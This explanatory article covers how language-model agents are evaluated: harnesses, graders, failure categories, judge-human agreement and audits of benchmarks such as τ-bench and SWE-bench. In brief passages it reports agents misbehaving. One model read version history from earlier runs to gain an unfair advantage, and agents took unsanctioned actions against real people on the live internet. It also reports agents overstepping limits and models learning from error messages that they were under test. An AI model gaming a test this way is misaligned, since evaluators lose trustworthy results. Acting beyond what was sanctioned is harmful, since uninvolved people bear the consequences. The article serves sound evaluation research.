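# How language model agents are tested, how their failures are labelled, and what the results say about reliability

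## What is a testing environment for a language model agent?

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text. A language model *agent* is a language model that uses tools in a loop to complete a task. It calls a tool, receives the result, and uses that result to choose its next action. The tools may search a database, edit a file or run a command. Companies already use agents to write software, browse websites and answer customers, and anyone who builds or buys an agent would like to know beforehand how often it will get the work wrong. The usual way to find out is to put the agent in a controlled copy of the workplace, give it a task, and grade what it leaves behind.

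The *environment* is whatever the agent acts on during a test: files, databases, websites, or a program that imitates people. A *benchmark* combines an environment with a fixed set of tasks and a way to grade the results, so researchers can give different agents the same test.

### One run from start to finish

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests agents on customer service, with one environment for a shop and one for an airline. It simulates the airline with a database of 500 customers, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations. Of the agent's 13 tools, six change the database, five look things up, one is a calculator, and one transfers the customer to a human colleague. A policy document sets out the airline's rules, and a second language model plays the customer. In one task, the customer asks to change a basic economy flight, which the policy forbids.

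The *evaluation harness* is the software that sets up the environment, runs the agent, records the run and calls the grader. It gives the model the policy document and a description of each tool, and it gives the simulated customer a private instruction with a name, a goal and some preferences. The *scaffold* consists of the prompts, tools and control loop around the model. The scaffold here is simple, since at each turn the model either writes to the customer or calls a tool, and the loop passes back the customer's reply or the tool's output.

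The customer opens with the request. The agent asks for the user ID and reservation number, calls a lookup tool, and gets back a record that lists the cabin as basic economy. The agent should refuse the change and offer to cancel the trip and book a new one instead. However, the policy lets a basic economy passenger cancel only within 24 hours of booking, if the airline cancelled the flight, or if the passenger has travel insurance that covers the reason. Before changing anything, the agent must list the details and get a yes from the customer. Then it makes two calls, one to cancel and one to book. The run ends when the simulated customer sends a stop marker or the agent has used up its 30 actions.

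The run leaves a changed database and a *trajectory*, the ordered record of the agent's messages and actions and the environment's responses. (Other writers call it a transcript, a trace or a log.) The harness passes these to the *grader*, which can be a set of tests, a rule, another model or a person. In τ-bench the grader is a rule, applied by software that compares the final database with the one a correct run would leave and checks the agent's messages for any information the customer needed. The task file lists the correct actions as a *reference solution*, which the agent never sees. The grader's decision is the *verdict*, which in τ-bench is a 1 or a 0.

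A test has to check the result of a run rather than rely on the agent's own account of it. In an example from Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* (January 2026), an agent finishes by saying "Your flight has been booked", but it has succeeded only if the reservation exists in the database. Anthropic also points out that evaluating "an agent" means evaluating the scaffold and the model together, so either may be at fault if the agent fails the airline task.

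### Errors during the run and the verdict after it

While making a legitimate booking, the agent might enter a payment ID that is not in the customer's profile. The tool returns "Error: payment not found", which becomes part of the model's next input, so the agent can look up the profile and try again. A coding agent can likewise learn of a mistake from a crashed command or from a failing test that it runs on its own work. The agent sees these errors while it can still recover, so a run with a dozen of them can end in a pass.

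The forbidden flight change produces no such message. Yao and colleagues wrote some of the airline's rules into the tools as automatic checks, but they put the ban on changing basic economy flights only in the policy document, reasoning that agents in real jobs have similar freedom. If the agent calls the tool to change such a flight, the change goes through. The customer is satisfied and ends the conversation. Nothing in the trajectory looks wrong to a reader who does not know the policy. The only *failure signal* (output showing that something went wrong) is the verdict, which arrives too late for the agent to act on it.

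So error messages don't reliably show which runs failed. Searching trajectories for the word "error" will find many runs that recovered and miss the run in which the agent wrongly changed the flight.

Error messages can also reveal to a model that it is in a test. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) describes how this happened in AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful requests. AgentHarm's error messages exposed a file path containing the word "benchmark", and researchers noticed only later.

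### How a framework arranges the parts

Building a new harness for every benchmark is slow. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) reports that setting up one benchmark could take a person-week, and that running its tasks one after another could take weeks. Shared frameworks handle most of this work. For instance, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, develops the open-source framework Inspect with Meridian Labs. The *Inspect* documentation lists more than 200 ready-made evaluations.

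UK AISI's *Tutorial* illustrates an agent test with a "capture the flag" exercise, a common format in computer security. The agent has to find a string of text, called the flag, hidden somewhere on a machine. The parts of the exercise correspond to those of the airline run, but Inspect has its own names for them.

| Part | Name in Inspect | In the capture-the-flag exercise |
|---|---|---|
| Task set | Dataset | Challenge prompts, each with the files it needs |
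| Agent | Solver | A model in a ready-made loop, with tools for shell commands and Python |
| Environment | Sandbox | A Linux machine in a Docker container |
| Stop conditions | Limits | At most 30 messages |
| Grader | Scorer | Pass if the flag appears in the submitted answer |
| Trajectory and verdict | Log | A file that opens in a viewer or loads into Python |

A container is a sealed-off part of a computer with its own files and programs. It protects the evaluator's machine from the agent's commands and lets every run begin from the same state. Runs that aren't isolated from each other can give misleading results. Anthropic warns that leftover files or exhausted memory can make several runs fail together for reasons unrelated to the agent. In some of its internal tests, its model Claude gained an unfair advantage by reading the version history left by earlier runs. Isolation can also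 be too strict. UK AISI found that some existing sandboxes ran Python code securely but cut the agent off from the internet or the file system, so it built its own set of plugins.

The agent works inside the container in a loop of model calls and tool calls. The model never executes anything itself. UK AISI's *Custom Tools* explains that the model produces a structured request, Inspect runs the corresponding function, and the result goes back to the model. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes the order of messages. A system message gives the model its role, and a user message gives it the task. The model then replies with up to three things: private reasoning, a visible comment and a tool call. The tool's output follows, and the cycle repeats. At each step the model receives the earlier messages but not its earlier reasoning, so the log can contain more than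 the model received. On long runs, Inspect can also shorten the history it sends to the model while keeping the full history on record. Someone trying to work out why an agent ignored an instruction at step 200 therefore needs to check whether the instruction was still in the model's input.

The loop normally ends when the model calls a special tool to submit its answer. According to UK AISI's *ReAct Agent*, models sometimes write that they will call a tool and then don't call it, in which case Inspect sends a short message asking the model to continue or submit. By default, the loop also ends if the conversation becomes longer than the model can take in at once. UK AISI's *Errors and Limits* describes further limits on time, messages and tokens (word fragments), which also end the loop when reached.

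Evaluators set these limits very differently. τ-bench allows 30 actions. Dubois and colleagues, who ran Cybench's 40 security challenges ten times, allowed 2.5 million tokens per attempt and didn't limit actions or clock time. Under a tight cap, an agent that is working soundly but slowly will fail, and readers can't tell from the score alone whether an agent ran into the cap or did the task badly.

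By default, Inspect reports timeouts, missing permissions and oversized outputs to the model, which may be able to recover by trying another command. It does not report a lost connection to the container, and the run ends in an error state instead of a verdict. Evaluators then have to choose whether to repeat such runs, drop them or count them as failures. Dubois and colleagues removed incomplete runs before their analysis.

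The agent normally doesn't see the verdict, but a common exception is when the evaluator allows several attempts. In Inspect, the grader then checks each submission, and the agent may continue after a wrong one. Inspect allows one attempt by default, but the capture-the-flag exercise allows three, and the Cybench runs had no limit. UK AISI's reasoning is that an engineer fixing a bug also sees test results between tries. That is fair for bug fixing, but it doesn't suit the airline agent, which in real use would already have changed the customer's flight before learning of a mistake.

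The harness behind the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), a project led from Princeton University, has much the same parts but is designed mainly to make scaffolds interchangeable. A scaffold only needs to provide one function that takes a task and returns the agent's responses. The harness runs the scaffold on a local computer, in a container or across hundreds of rented machines, keeps it separate from the benchmark's own software, and records the cost of every model call. Kapoor and colleagues found faults that scores alone would not reveal. Some scaffolds failed silently, which made the agent look worse than it was, and some providers replaced a model without notice while keeping its name.

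### From question-and-answer tests to interactive benchmarks

Most tests of earlier language models consisted of a prompt, a response and a grade. Inspect still includes many such tests. In SimpleQA, for example, the model answers a short factual question once, and a grading model compares its answer with a stored one. This kind of test needs no container, loop or stop conditions, and it produces almost no trajectory to read.

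Many interactive benchmarks appeared in 2023. SWE-bench tested whether models could write code changes that resolve real bug reports and requests from public software projects. WebArena had agents carry out tasks on working websites, and GAIA combined web search with reasoning. Yao and colleagues observed that benchmarks from this period typically gave the agent all the information at the start, with no one to question and no domain-specific rules to follow. Their own benchmark, τ-bench, added both in June 2024. GPT-4o, the best of the 12 models they tested, passed 35 percent of the airline tasks. Also in 2024, CORE-Bench tested agents on reproducing the results of published computational research, and AssistantBench tested them on longer web tasks.

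Scores have since risen. Anthropic reported in January 2026 that the best models had gone from 40 percent to over 80 percent in a year on SWE-bench Verified, a selection of the original tasks. The agents under test have changed too. Evaluators using Inspect can now test a complete commercial product, such as Claude Code or Codex CLI, in place of the earlier simple loop with two tools.

### What people use verdicts for

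The most familiar use of these verdicts is to rank models by their average score on a benchmark. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, write that such scores influence decisions about release, funding and deployment, even though people know that benchmarks are limited in what they measure.

Product teams can rerun the same tasks after every change to an agent and use the verdicts to check whether anything broke. Without a test suite, Anthropic argues, a team learns of faults from complaints and can only hope that its repairs break nothing else. Tasks that were once hard for an agent can later move into a regression suite, where the pass rate should stay near 100 percent and any drop is a warning. Teams with test suites can also adopt a new model within days, while others spend weeks testing it.

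Verdicts can also be used to train models. Yao and colleagues call their verdict of 1 or 0 a "reward", a term from reinforcement learning, in which a model is adjusted to raise a score. A mistaken verdict does more harm in training than in a ranking, because training on it strengthens the wrong behaviour.

Each of these uses relies on the verdict as evidence of something else. Kirgis and colleagues divide that inference into three steps that can fail separately: from score to ability, from ability to usefulness in real work, and from ability to safe conduct.

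A score stops reflecting ability when the grader misjudges the work. A *false failure* is a failing verdict on work that did what the task asked, and a *false pass* is the reverse. Anthropic gives a borderline case that resembles the airline run. Its model Opus 4.5 "failed" a flight-booking task in τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, because it used a loophole in the airline's policy to find a better solution for the customer than the reference solution. Whether that counts as a false failure depends on whether the task was meant to test good service or obedience to the airline's intentions.

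An agent may have the ability to do a task and still be of little use. Kirgis and colleagues cite web agents that get stuck on pop-ups and on the puzzles websites use to keep out automated visitors, so improvements elsewhere help little. They concede that whether a problem belongs to this link or the previous one can depend on what the benchmark is meant to measure. For example, a token limit that cuts the agent short spoils a measurement of general skill at cyberattacks. The measurement is sound if the benchmark is only meant to test one model with one scaffold on one budget, but the result may not carry over to a user with a larger budget.

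Testers need separate evidence that an agent acted safely, because a score based on the end state doesn't show how the agent got there or how bad a failure was. A coding agent that fails because of a typo gets the same 0 as one that fails by deleting a whole branch of the project. Agents can also cause harm outside the test. UK AISI examined 122 runs of one challenge and found 10 in which an agent had taken unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people and organisations.

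## How does a grader decide whether a run has failed?

A grader checks one part of what a run leaves behind, such as a code change, a database, a written answer or the trajectory. Anthropic recommends grading with code where possible, models where code can't do it, and people sparingly, mainly to check the automatic grades. Most well-known agent benchmarks use code to grade runs.

### Hidden unit tests

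A unit test is a short program that runs a piece of software and checks the result. SWE-bench grades agents with unit tests that programmers wrote when they fixed the same problem.

To build the benchmark, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *SWE-bench*, collected about 90,000 pull requests (proposed code changes) from 12 popular Python projects. They kept accepted ones that resolved a reported issue and also changed the project's tests. They separated each pull request into its tests and its fix, and the fix became the reference solution. Then they ran the tests before and after applying the fix and sorted them by result:

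- *Fail-to-pass* tests failed before the fix and passed after it. They check that the agent has solved the problem.
- *Pass-to-pass* tests passed both times. They check that the agent hasn't broken anything that used to work.

A task needed at least one fail-to-pass test to stay in the benchmark, and 2,294 tasks remained after all the filters. The median task has one fail-to-pass test and 51 pass-to-pass tests.

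One task comes from pylint, a project that makes tools for checking Python code. A user complains that a program for drawing diagrams of code ignores type hints, which are notes on what kind of value a variable holds. The agent receives this complaint and the code as it stood before the fix, but not the tests or the reference solution. It edits the code, and the harness saves the edits as a patch, a file that lists the lines to add and remove. Grading then takes five steps:

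1. Reset the code to its original state and install it in a prepared environment.
2. Add the hidden tests.
3. Apply the agent's patch. If that fails, try to repair the patch's formatting and apply it again.
4. Run the tests and save the log.
5. Read each test's result from the log and compare it with the list of required tests.

The run passes only if all fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass tests pass. A test missing from the log counts as failed. If the patch still can't be applied after the repair, the run scores zero.

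These tests check behaviour, so a fix can pass even if it looks nothing like the original. They don't measure whether the code is readable. Brand and Denain (2025) point out in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* that the harness runs only the test files that the original pull request changed, so a patch can break something elsewhere in the project and still pass.

Hidden tests can also depend on details the agent had no way of knowing. The pylint tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which appears in the reference solution but not in the complaint. An agent that handles type hints correctly but gives its function another name will fail at the import, before the tests check any diagrams. This example comes from OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), an audit that found serious flaws in more than half of the 138 difficult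 tasks it examined.

### Comparison of the final database

τ-bench grades customer service by the records the agent leaves behind. In one of its shop tasks, the simulated customer is Mei Davis, who wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. The private instruction adds that if only one of these is possible, Davis prefers whichever saves the most money, but wants to know the savings both ways.

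The agent has the shop's policy document, which allows only one return or exchange per delivered order. It has to look up the order, work out both savings, tell Davis what they are, and get a yes before acting. The model playing Davis receives the agent's messages but not its tool calls. The reference solution contains one database change and two figures that the agent must mention, 54.04 and 41.64. The database change is the return of the water bottle, with the refund going to a particular credit card.

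After the conversation, the grader needs a correct database for comparison. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *UniACE*, a framework that runs τ-bench and six other benchmarks, produce one by replaying the reference actions from the same starting state. The score is then a product:

reward = (database matches) × (required information given)

Each factor is 1 or 0. If the agent returns the bottle but never mentions 41.64, the reward is 0.

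The comparison lets the agent look things up in any order and phrase its messages as it likes. But the method works only if each task has exactly one correct final database. If the instruction doesn't say which card the customer prefers, for example, two good runs can end with different databases. Yao and colleagues therefore ran every shop task more than 40 times with GPT-4 Turbo and examined the tasks with few or no successes. When they later read 40 failed GPT-4o runs, they traced four to typos or ambiguities they had missed in the customer's instructions, and corrected them.

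A matching database doesn't show that the agent followed the policy. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could return the bottle without asking for confirmation, which breaks the rules, and still get a reward of 1. When they removed the policy document from GPT-4o's prompt, its airline score fell from 33 to 11 percent, but its shop score fell only from 61 to 57 percent. A pass on a shop task is therefore weak evidence that the agent used the policy, since common sense was usually enough.

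The result also depends on the model that plays the customer. In one failed run, the simulated customer approved the agent's recommended lamp without checking that it had the right features. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) cites an experiment on the shop tasks in which success rates varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the customer.

### Answer matching and task-specific scripts

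Answer matching compares the agent's final answer with a stored one. It takes little compute and gives the same result every time, but it ignores how the agent reached the answer, and it can be too literal. Anthropic found that CORE-Bench rejected "96.12" because the stored answer was "96.124991…". Opus 4.5's score on that benchmark rose from 42 to 95 percent after researchers fixed this and other faults and switched to a less restrictive scaffold. Matching can also be too loose. τ-bench only checks that the required figures appear somewhere in the agent's messages, so an agent that swapped the two savings when reporting them to Davis would still meet that requirement.

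Many tasks, such as configuring a server or editing a spreadsheet, have no single answer to match, so the benchmark's author writes a checking script for each task. Terminal-Bench tests agents on command-line work. According to Epoch AI, a research group, each of its tasks is a folder with an instruction, a Docker environment and a test script. The script can inspect anything that remains on the machine after the run. In OSWorld, where agents operate a whole desktop computer, scripts check files, application settings, databases and parts of the screen. WebArena's scripts check the web address and the page, and for tasks that involve an order, they also check the shop's records.

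Such scripts take a lot of work to write. Dong, Zhan and Hu (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, note that OSWorld's developers reported spending twice as much effort on each task's checking script as on the task itself. A script can also give the wrong result when an agent does something its author did not foresee. Anthropic describes Terminal-Bench tasks that asked for a program without saying where to save it, while the test script looked in only one place.

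### Rubrics and human review

A script can confirm that a refund went through, but not that the agent explained it clearly. To judge the explanation, evaluators write a *rubric*, a list of criteria, and have a second language model apply it. In an example from Anthropic, code checks that the refund went through and was no more than $100. A model judge checks that the agent showed empathy, explained the outcome clearly and based its replies on the policy it had looked up. A judge that reads the whole trajectory could also detect that an agent had returned Davis's bottle without permission.

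A model judge can give the same run different grades, or invent a reason for its grade. Anthropic advises using a separate judge for each criterion and letting each judge answer "Unknown" when it lacks the information to decide.

People can judge work as a whole, including qualities that nobody thought to put in a rubric. Experts in various occupations wrote the tasks in OpenAI's GDPval benchmark, and trained reviewers grade the work. Human grading is slow and expensive, and people also disagree with one another. Anthropic considers a task good if two experts would independently reach the same verdict.

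### How to check a model judge against people

To check a model judge's accuracy, researchers have people grade a sample of the same runs. For *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a benchmark for agents that work with images and tools, researchers drew 100 runs at random, 20 from each of five agents. Three experts graded all 100 without knowing the judge's verdicts. They had exactly the same information as the judge, so different evidence could not explain any disagreement.

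The obvious measure is the percentage of runs on which judge and people agree, but this can be high by luck. If nearly all runs fail, two graders who both write "fail" almost every time will agree on most of them without reading anything. *Cohen's κ* (kappa) corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the two graders would agree if each gave verdicts at random but at its usual rate. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no better than chance.

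*AgentLTL* (2026) shows how much correcting for chance can lower an agreement score, although it compares a model judge with an automatic rule rather than with people. Both classified whether the agent's tool results supported its answer, and they agreed on 77.6 percent of 1,917 runs. The rule classified 20.9 percent of answers as supported, and the judge only 6.4 percent. At those rates, chance alone would give 0.209 × 0.064 + 0.791 × 0.936, or about 75.4 percent agreement, so κ is only 0.09.

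Judges can do much better. *iPrefBench* (October 2026), a benchmark for phone agents that must respect a user's preferences, compared its judge with people on 100 trajectories. They agreed on 97.0 percent of task verdicts (κ = 0.94) and 95.7 percent of individual criteria (κ = 0.89). The task figures imply chance agreement of about 50 percent, so chance explains little of the result. A second judge, Gemini 3.7 Flash, agreed with the first on 96.4 percent of task verdicts. But only one person graded each of the 100 trajectories, so this comparison can't measure how often two people would have disagreed.

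A judge can't realistically be expected to agree with human experts more than the experts agree with one another. In *ClawTrack* (2026), three experts and a judge scored 50 steps taken by agents. The judge's κ with the experts was 0.851, close to the experts' 0.874 with one another.

A judge that is reliable on one criterion may be poor on another. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) tested agents that explain the inner workings of a neural network. Judges and people agreed well on whether the agent got the task right (κ = 0.86) and fairly well on its description (0.75), but not on whether its plan for checking the explanation was sound (0.48). People also agreed less with each other about the plans, and the researchers excluded that criterion from their official results. How the judge grades also matters. In *iOSWorld* (2026),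 another phone benchmark, a judge that graded each step separately was more lenient than people, and its κ was only 0.51 to 0.61.

κ can also make a judge look worse than it is. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) used judges to spot coding agents that overstepped their limits. For two kinds of violation that hardly ever occurred, Gemini 3 Flash had a κ slightly below zero despite high raw agreement. When almost every run is clean, chance agreement is close to 100 percent, and a few disputed cases are enough to wipe out the score. A reader therefore needs the raw agreement and the frequency of each verdict as well as κ.

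Caban surveyed 55 papers on agent evaluation and found that 26 reported no measure of agreement corrected for chance. The survey deliberately looked for known problems, so the share across the field may be lower. Caban adds that Cohen's κ is only valid for two fixed graders who both grade every item. Larger panels need related measures, such as Fleiss' κ or Krippendorff's α.

### Timeouts, crashes and refusals

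Some runs never get as far as a proper grade. SWE-bench's *Evaluation Guide* sorts results as follows.

| Recorded as | What happened | Graded by the tests? |
|---|---|---|
| Resolved | All required tests passed | Yes |
| Unresolved | The tests ran but did not all pass | Yes |
| Empty patch | The agent's submission contained no changes | No |
| Error | The patch didn't apply, the container didn't start or the run timed out | No |
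| Incomplete | The evaluator submitted nothing for this task | No |

The headline score is the percentage of tasks resolved, so every other outcome lowers it equally. Suppose an agent resolves 60 of 100 tasks, fails the tests on 30, and ends in an error on the other 10. It has resolved 60 percent of all tasks, but 67 percent of those the tests graded. The fairer number depends on why the 10 errors occurred.

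An agent can fail a task because its patch cannot be applied, in which case the tests never run on its code. In the original SWE-bench experiments, Claude 2 produced a patch that could be applied on only 43 percent of tasks, and unusable patches caused most of its failures. These failures are the agent's fault, but they show a different weakness from misunderstanding the bug.

Sometimes the scaffold causes the failure. Brand and Denain found that some models often couldn't call the tools in their scaffold, and each such run counted as a failure. When Zhu and colleagues reran a set of database tasks with GPT-3.5 Turbo, using structured tool calls instead of a text format for actions, the score rose from 36.7 to 63.3 percent. The trajectories suggest that the old software often couldn't read the model's commands.

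A run can also fail because of the machine it runs on. According to ZenML, a software company, Anthropic noticed that about 6 percent of tasks in its internal runs of Terminal-Bench 2.0 were failing because of container errors unrelated to the model. Errors at that rate are enough to change the ranking of agents whose scores are a few points apart.

Runs that hit a time limit are harder to classify, because a slow agent may be of no use to someone in a hurry. Terminal-Bench largely removed the issue in version 4.0 by giving every task eight hours, which the leading models rarely or never use up. Most of the remaining errors are refusals and replies that exceeded the model's maximum length. The maintainers removed two tasks because a refusal doesn't show whether the model could have done them.

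Running out of time can even be the right result. *SentinelBench* (2026) tests agents that watch for an event, such as a post reaching a certain number of likes. In some tasks the event never happens, and the agent passes only if it is still watching when the simulation ends.

Dropping every run without a grade can inflate an agent's score, because the agent may have caused the failure itself, for example by running a command that uses up all the memory and crashes the container. SWE-bench separately counts likely infrastructure failures and ambiguous ones, which could come from either the environment or the patch, and keeps both in the total. Publishing those counts beside the score lets readers see how much of the failure rate is in doubt.

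### Pass/fail or graded credit?

A pass/fail verdict also hides differences between properly graded runs. Anthropic recommends partial credit for tasks with several parts. A support agent that identifies the problem and verifies the customer, but fails to issue the refund, has done better than one that fails immediately. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026) assesses every step of a desktop agent's work to determine which subgoal the step served and whether it made progress.

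Dong and colleagues looked instead at the information lost among runs that pass. In November 2026 they re-scored published runs from eight benchmarks and sorted the top agents into tiers, grouping agents whose scores were too close to tell apart statistically. The top ten on SWE-bench Verified all fell into one tier. Their scores spanned 3.6 percentage points, and no agent was more than 1.4 points ahead of the next. The statistical test could reliably detect only gaps of about 6.3 points or more. More tasks or more runs per task would help detect smaller gaps.

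Another problem with pass/fail grading against a reference is that an agent gets no credit for beating the reference. ALE-Bench sets 40 programming contests and normally uses the contest score, which separates its top ten into three tiers. When Dong and colleagues replaced the score with a pass/fail test against the median human contestant, the three tiers became one, although nearly half of all runs had beaten that human. Partial credit for runs below the human's level made no difference. A harder test, against the contest winner, split the newest models into two tiers, but 89 percent of the older models scored zero on every task.

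Their solution is a score with room above the reference:

score = gate × min(3, max(0, log(J/B) / log(R/B)))

Here J is the run's result, B is a weak baseline and R is a strong reference, such as an expert's result. The gate is 1 if the work passes a basic validity check and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose the task is to speed up a program that takes 80 seconds, and an expert got it down to 20. A run that reaches 40 seconds scores 0.5, one that matches the expert scores 1, and one that reaches 5 seconds scores 2. A run that reaches 1.25 seconds scores 3, the maximum.

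The logarithm makes the score the same whether the benchmark records seconds or minutes, and it gives equal credit for each halving of the runtime. The maximum of 3 keeps one unusual task from dominating the average. Without it, a single task on which the expert had improved the speed by only 0.1 percent would have contributed a third of the total score on one benchmark. For quantities with no natural zero, such as the metrics in data-science competitions, Dong and colleagues use a linear version with the same limits.

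Five of the eight benchmarks had published detailed enough results to compare the two approaches.

| Benchmark | What agents do | Runs that beat the reference | Tiers, pass/fail | Tiers, graded score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench | Programming contests | 47.8% | 1 | 3 |
| AlgoTune | Speed up numerical programs | 70.6% | 2 | 3 |
| SWE-fficiency | Speed up real software projects | 36.3% | 4 | 4 |
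| MLE-bench | Data-science competitions | 10.8% | 4 | 3 |
| METR's tasks | Mostly software tasks | 3.7% | 3 | Not available |

The graded score was clearly better than pass/fail at separating the best agents on ALE-Bench, a little better on AlgoTune, and slightly worse on MLE-bench, where pass/fail already separated them. The case for using a graded score is therefore strongest where most leading agents already pass.

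Graded scores can matter to users even when they don't change a ranking. Some Terminal-Bench scripts measure how fast the agent's program runs, compare that speed with a threshold, and discard the measurement. Dong and colleagues reran 13 such tasks and kept the measurements. On one task, three models passed every time, but Claude Opus 5's programs had a median speedup of 10.9 times, compared with 1.3 times for the other two models.

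Many tasks have no comparable quantity to measure. Only 18 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 are graded by comparing a quantity with a threshold, and Dong and colleagues found no such tasks in samples from SWE-bench Verified, OSWorld-Verified and τ²-bench. For example, a customer who asks for a particular flight gains nothing if the agent does more than was asked.

Partial credit can also reward useless work. On the median SWE-bench task, an agent that changed nothing would pass 51 of the 52 required tests and score 98 percent without fixing the bug. *Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues* (2026) keeps the all-or-nothing rule partly so that near misses like this are still counted as failures. Measures of consistency, such as the chance that an agent succeeds on every one of several attempts, also require each run to be marked as either a pass or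 a fail.

Dong and colleagues also keep a binary verdict, since each run either passes the gate or fails it. They propose reporting how many runs pass, then how good the work was, with cost listed separately. A run that the gate rejects scores zero however fast its program is, even if the run was valid and the gate rejected it by mistake.

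## How often is the verdict wrong?

A grader can fail correct work or pass incorrect work, and these errors can cancel out in the score. Suppose an agent attempts 1,000 tasks and actually solves 700, and the grader fails 10 percent of the correct solutions and passes 20 percent of the incorrect ones.

| | Verdict: pass | Verdict: fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work that did the task | 630 | 70 | 700 |
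| Work that did not | 60 | 240 | 300 |
| Total | 690 | 310 | 1,000 |

The score is 69 percent, one point below the true 70 percent, because the two kinds of error nearly cancel. Of the 690 recorded passes, 60 are incorrect work, and of the 310 recorded failures, 70 are correct work. These errors barely change the average, but an engineer who reads the failed runs to learn what the agent does badly will spend almost a quarter of the time on correct work.

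The accurate average here is luck. If *p* is the share of tasks the agent truly solves, *f* the share of good work that the grader fails, and *g* the share of bad work that it passes, then

score = p(1 − f) + (1 − p)g

As agents improve, false failures become more common relative to false passes, even if the grader stays the same, because more of the work it grades is correct.

| Tasks truly solved | Score | Share of recorded failures that are false |
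|---|---|---|
| 30% | 41% | 5% |
| 70% | 69% | 23% |
| 90% | 83% | 53% |

This grader scores the weak agent too high and the strong agent too low, which shrinks a real gap of 60 points to 42. More than half of the strong agent's recorded failures are successes that the grader got wrong. A benchmark that worked well in its first year can therefore become a poor guide to what the best agents still get wrong.

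Evaluators could calculate the true success rate from the score if they knew *f* and *g*, but they rarely know either. Most audits instead count flawed tasks, which is different from counting wrong verdicts because a flaw may affect one run of a task but not another.

### Tests that are too narrow or too wide

SWE-bench Verified was meant to be a version of SWE-bench without faulty tasks. Three engineers reviewed each of 1,699 tasks, and OpenAI kept the 500 without major problems. By February 2026 the best score had risen only six points in six months, to 80.9 percent, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models or the tasks.

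OpenAI picked the 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task independently, and another team checked every problem they raised. They found material flaws in the tests or description of 82 tasks (59.4 percent).

The most common flaw, found in 35.5 percent of the audited tasks, was tests that were too narrow, meaning they accept only one particular implementation. The pylint tests, for example, import a function by a name the agent could not know. In another 18.8 percent, the tests were too wide, meaning they check for requirements that are not in the description. The rest had other problems.

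A task from sympy, a Python library for symbolic mathematics, has tests that are too wide. The task concerns a function that solves equations of the form xⁿ = a mod p. The agent receives a complaint that the function misses the root x = 0 when p divides a. The original pull request fixed this and two other problems in the function, and its tests cover all three. In OpenAI's runs, models often fixed the described bug correctly but failed the tests for the other two problems, which they hadn't been told about.

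The figure of 59.4 percent applies only to the audited sample, which was drawn from tasks that are often failed. Flawed tests cause failures, so such a sample will contain far more of them than a random sample would. For the whole benchmark, the audit supports a minimum of 16.4 percent, which is the share if the 82 flawed tasks are the only ones among the 500 and the other 362 unaudited tasks are all sound.

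The tests for the other 362 tasks probably don't reject much good work, since o3 solved those tasks consistently, but they could be too weak to catch bad work. A search that starts from failures will never find such false passes. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) gives reason to suspect that some exist. It found that maintainers would turn down roughly half of the changes that pass, although not always because the change fails to fix the bug.

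Writing for Epoch AI in June 2025, Brand and Denain had arrived at a much lower figure. They found 85 tasks that none of the top five submissions on the leaderboard had solved, inspected 40 of them by hand, and judged 14 invalid. If the same proportion holds for all 85, about 6 percent of the benchmark is invalid. Applying that proportion to tasks that only one or two of the submissions had solved as well gives 10 percent. They settled on a range of 5 to 10 percent, which still appears on Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page.

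OpenAI's minimum is higher than Epoch AI's maximum, so at least one of them is wrong. The difference probably comes from Epoch AI's extrapolation. Its maximum assumes that a task is sound if three of the five submissions solved it, but an agent can pass an unfair test by guessing the expected name or by having seen the original fix in training. Leniency doesn't explain the difference, because Brand and Denain were deliberately strict. They counted one task as invalid because the complaint mentions negative hours and the tests also check negative minutes. OpenAI's audit used more reviewers per task and covered more than three times as many tasks. Its minimum seems better supported, though a proper estimate would need a random sample from all 500 tasks, and neither team drew one.

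### How agents scored 80 percent on a benchmark with 30 percent broken tasks

In February, OpenAI advised switching to SWE-Bench Pro, which uses longer tasks from a wider range of projects. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported an audit of those tasks as well.

This time the audit began with software. An automatic filter read the instructions, the tests and earlier attempts by models, and it flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. OpenAI then had these reviewed twice. In one review, agents with access to the project's code ran tests and examined failed attempts, several times per task, and a researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4 percent of the benchmark. In the other, five experienced engineers looked at each task, and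 they found 249, or 34.1 percent. OpenAI sorted the flaws into four types:

- Overly strict tests enforce details of the implementation that the prompt doesn't mention.
- Underspecified prompts leave out requirements that the tests enforce and that an agent couldn't reasonably infer.
- Low-coverage tests check too little of the requested feature, so incomplete work can pass.
- Misleading prompts point the agent towards the wrong behaviour or contradict the tests.

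The low-coverage tests produce false passes, and the other flaws mainly produce false failures. The two reviews differed most over low coverage. It was the most common label among the engineers for 9.4 percent of the benchmark's tasks, and among the agents for 4.1 percent. Both reviews covered only the flagged tasks, so neither count includes flaws that the filter missed in the other 445.

OpenAI put the overall figure at about 30 percent and withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark, five months after making it.

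A broken task is one whose verdict can't be trusted, and an agent can still pass it. A score of 80.3 percent means about 587 passes. The engineers counted 482 sound tasks and 249 broken ones, so an agent with that score must have passed at least 105 broken tasks, even if it passed every sound one. On the lower count of 200 broken tasks, it must have passed at least 56 of them.

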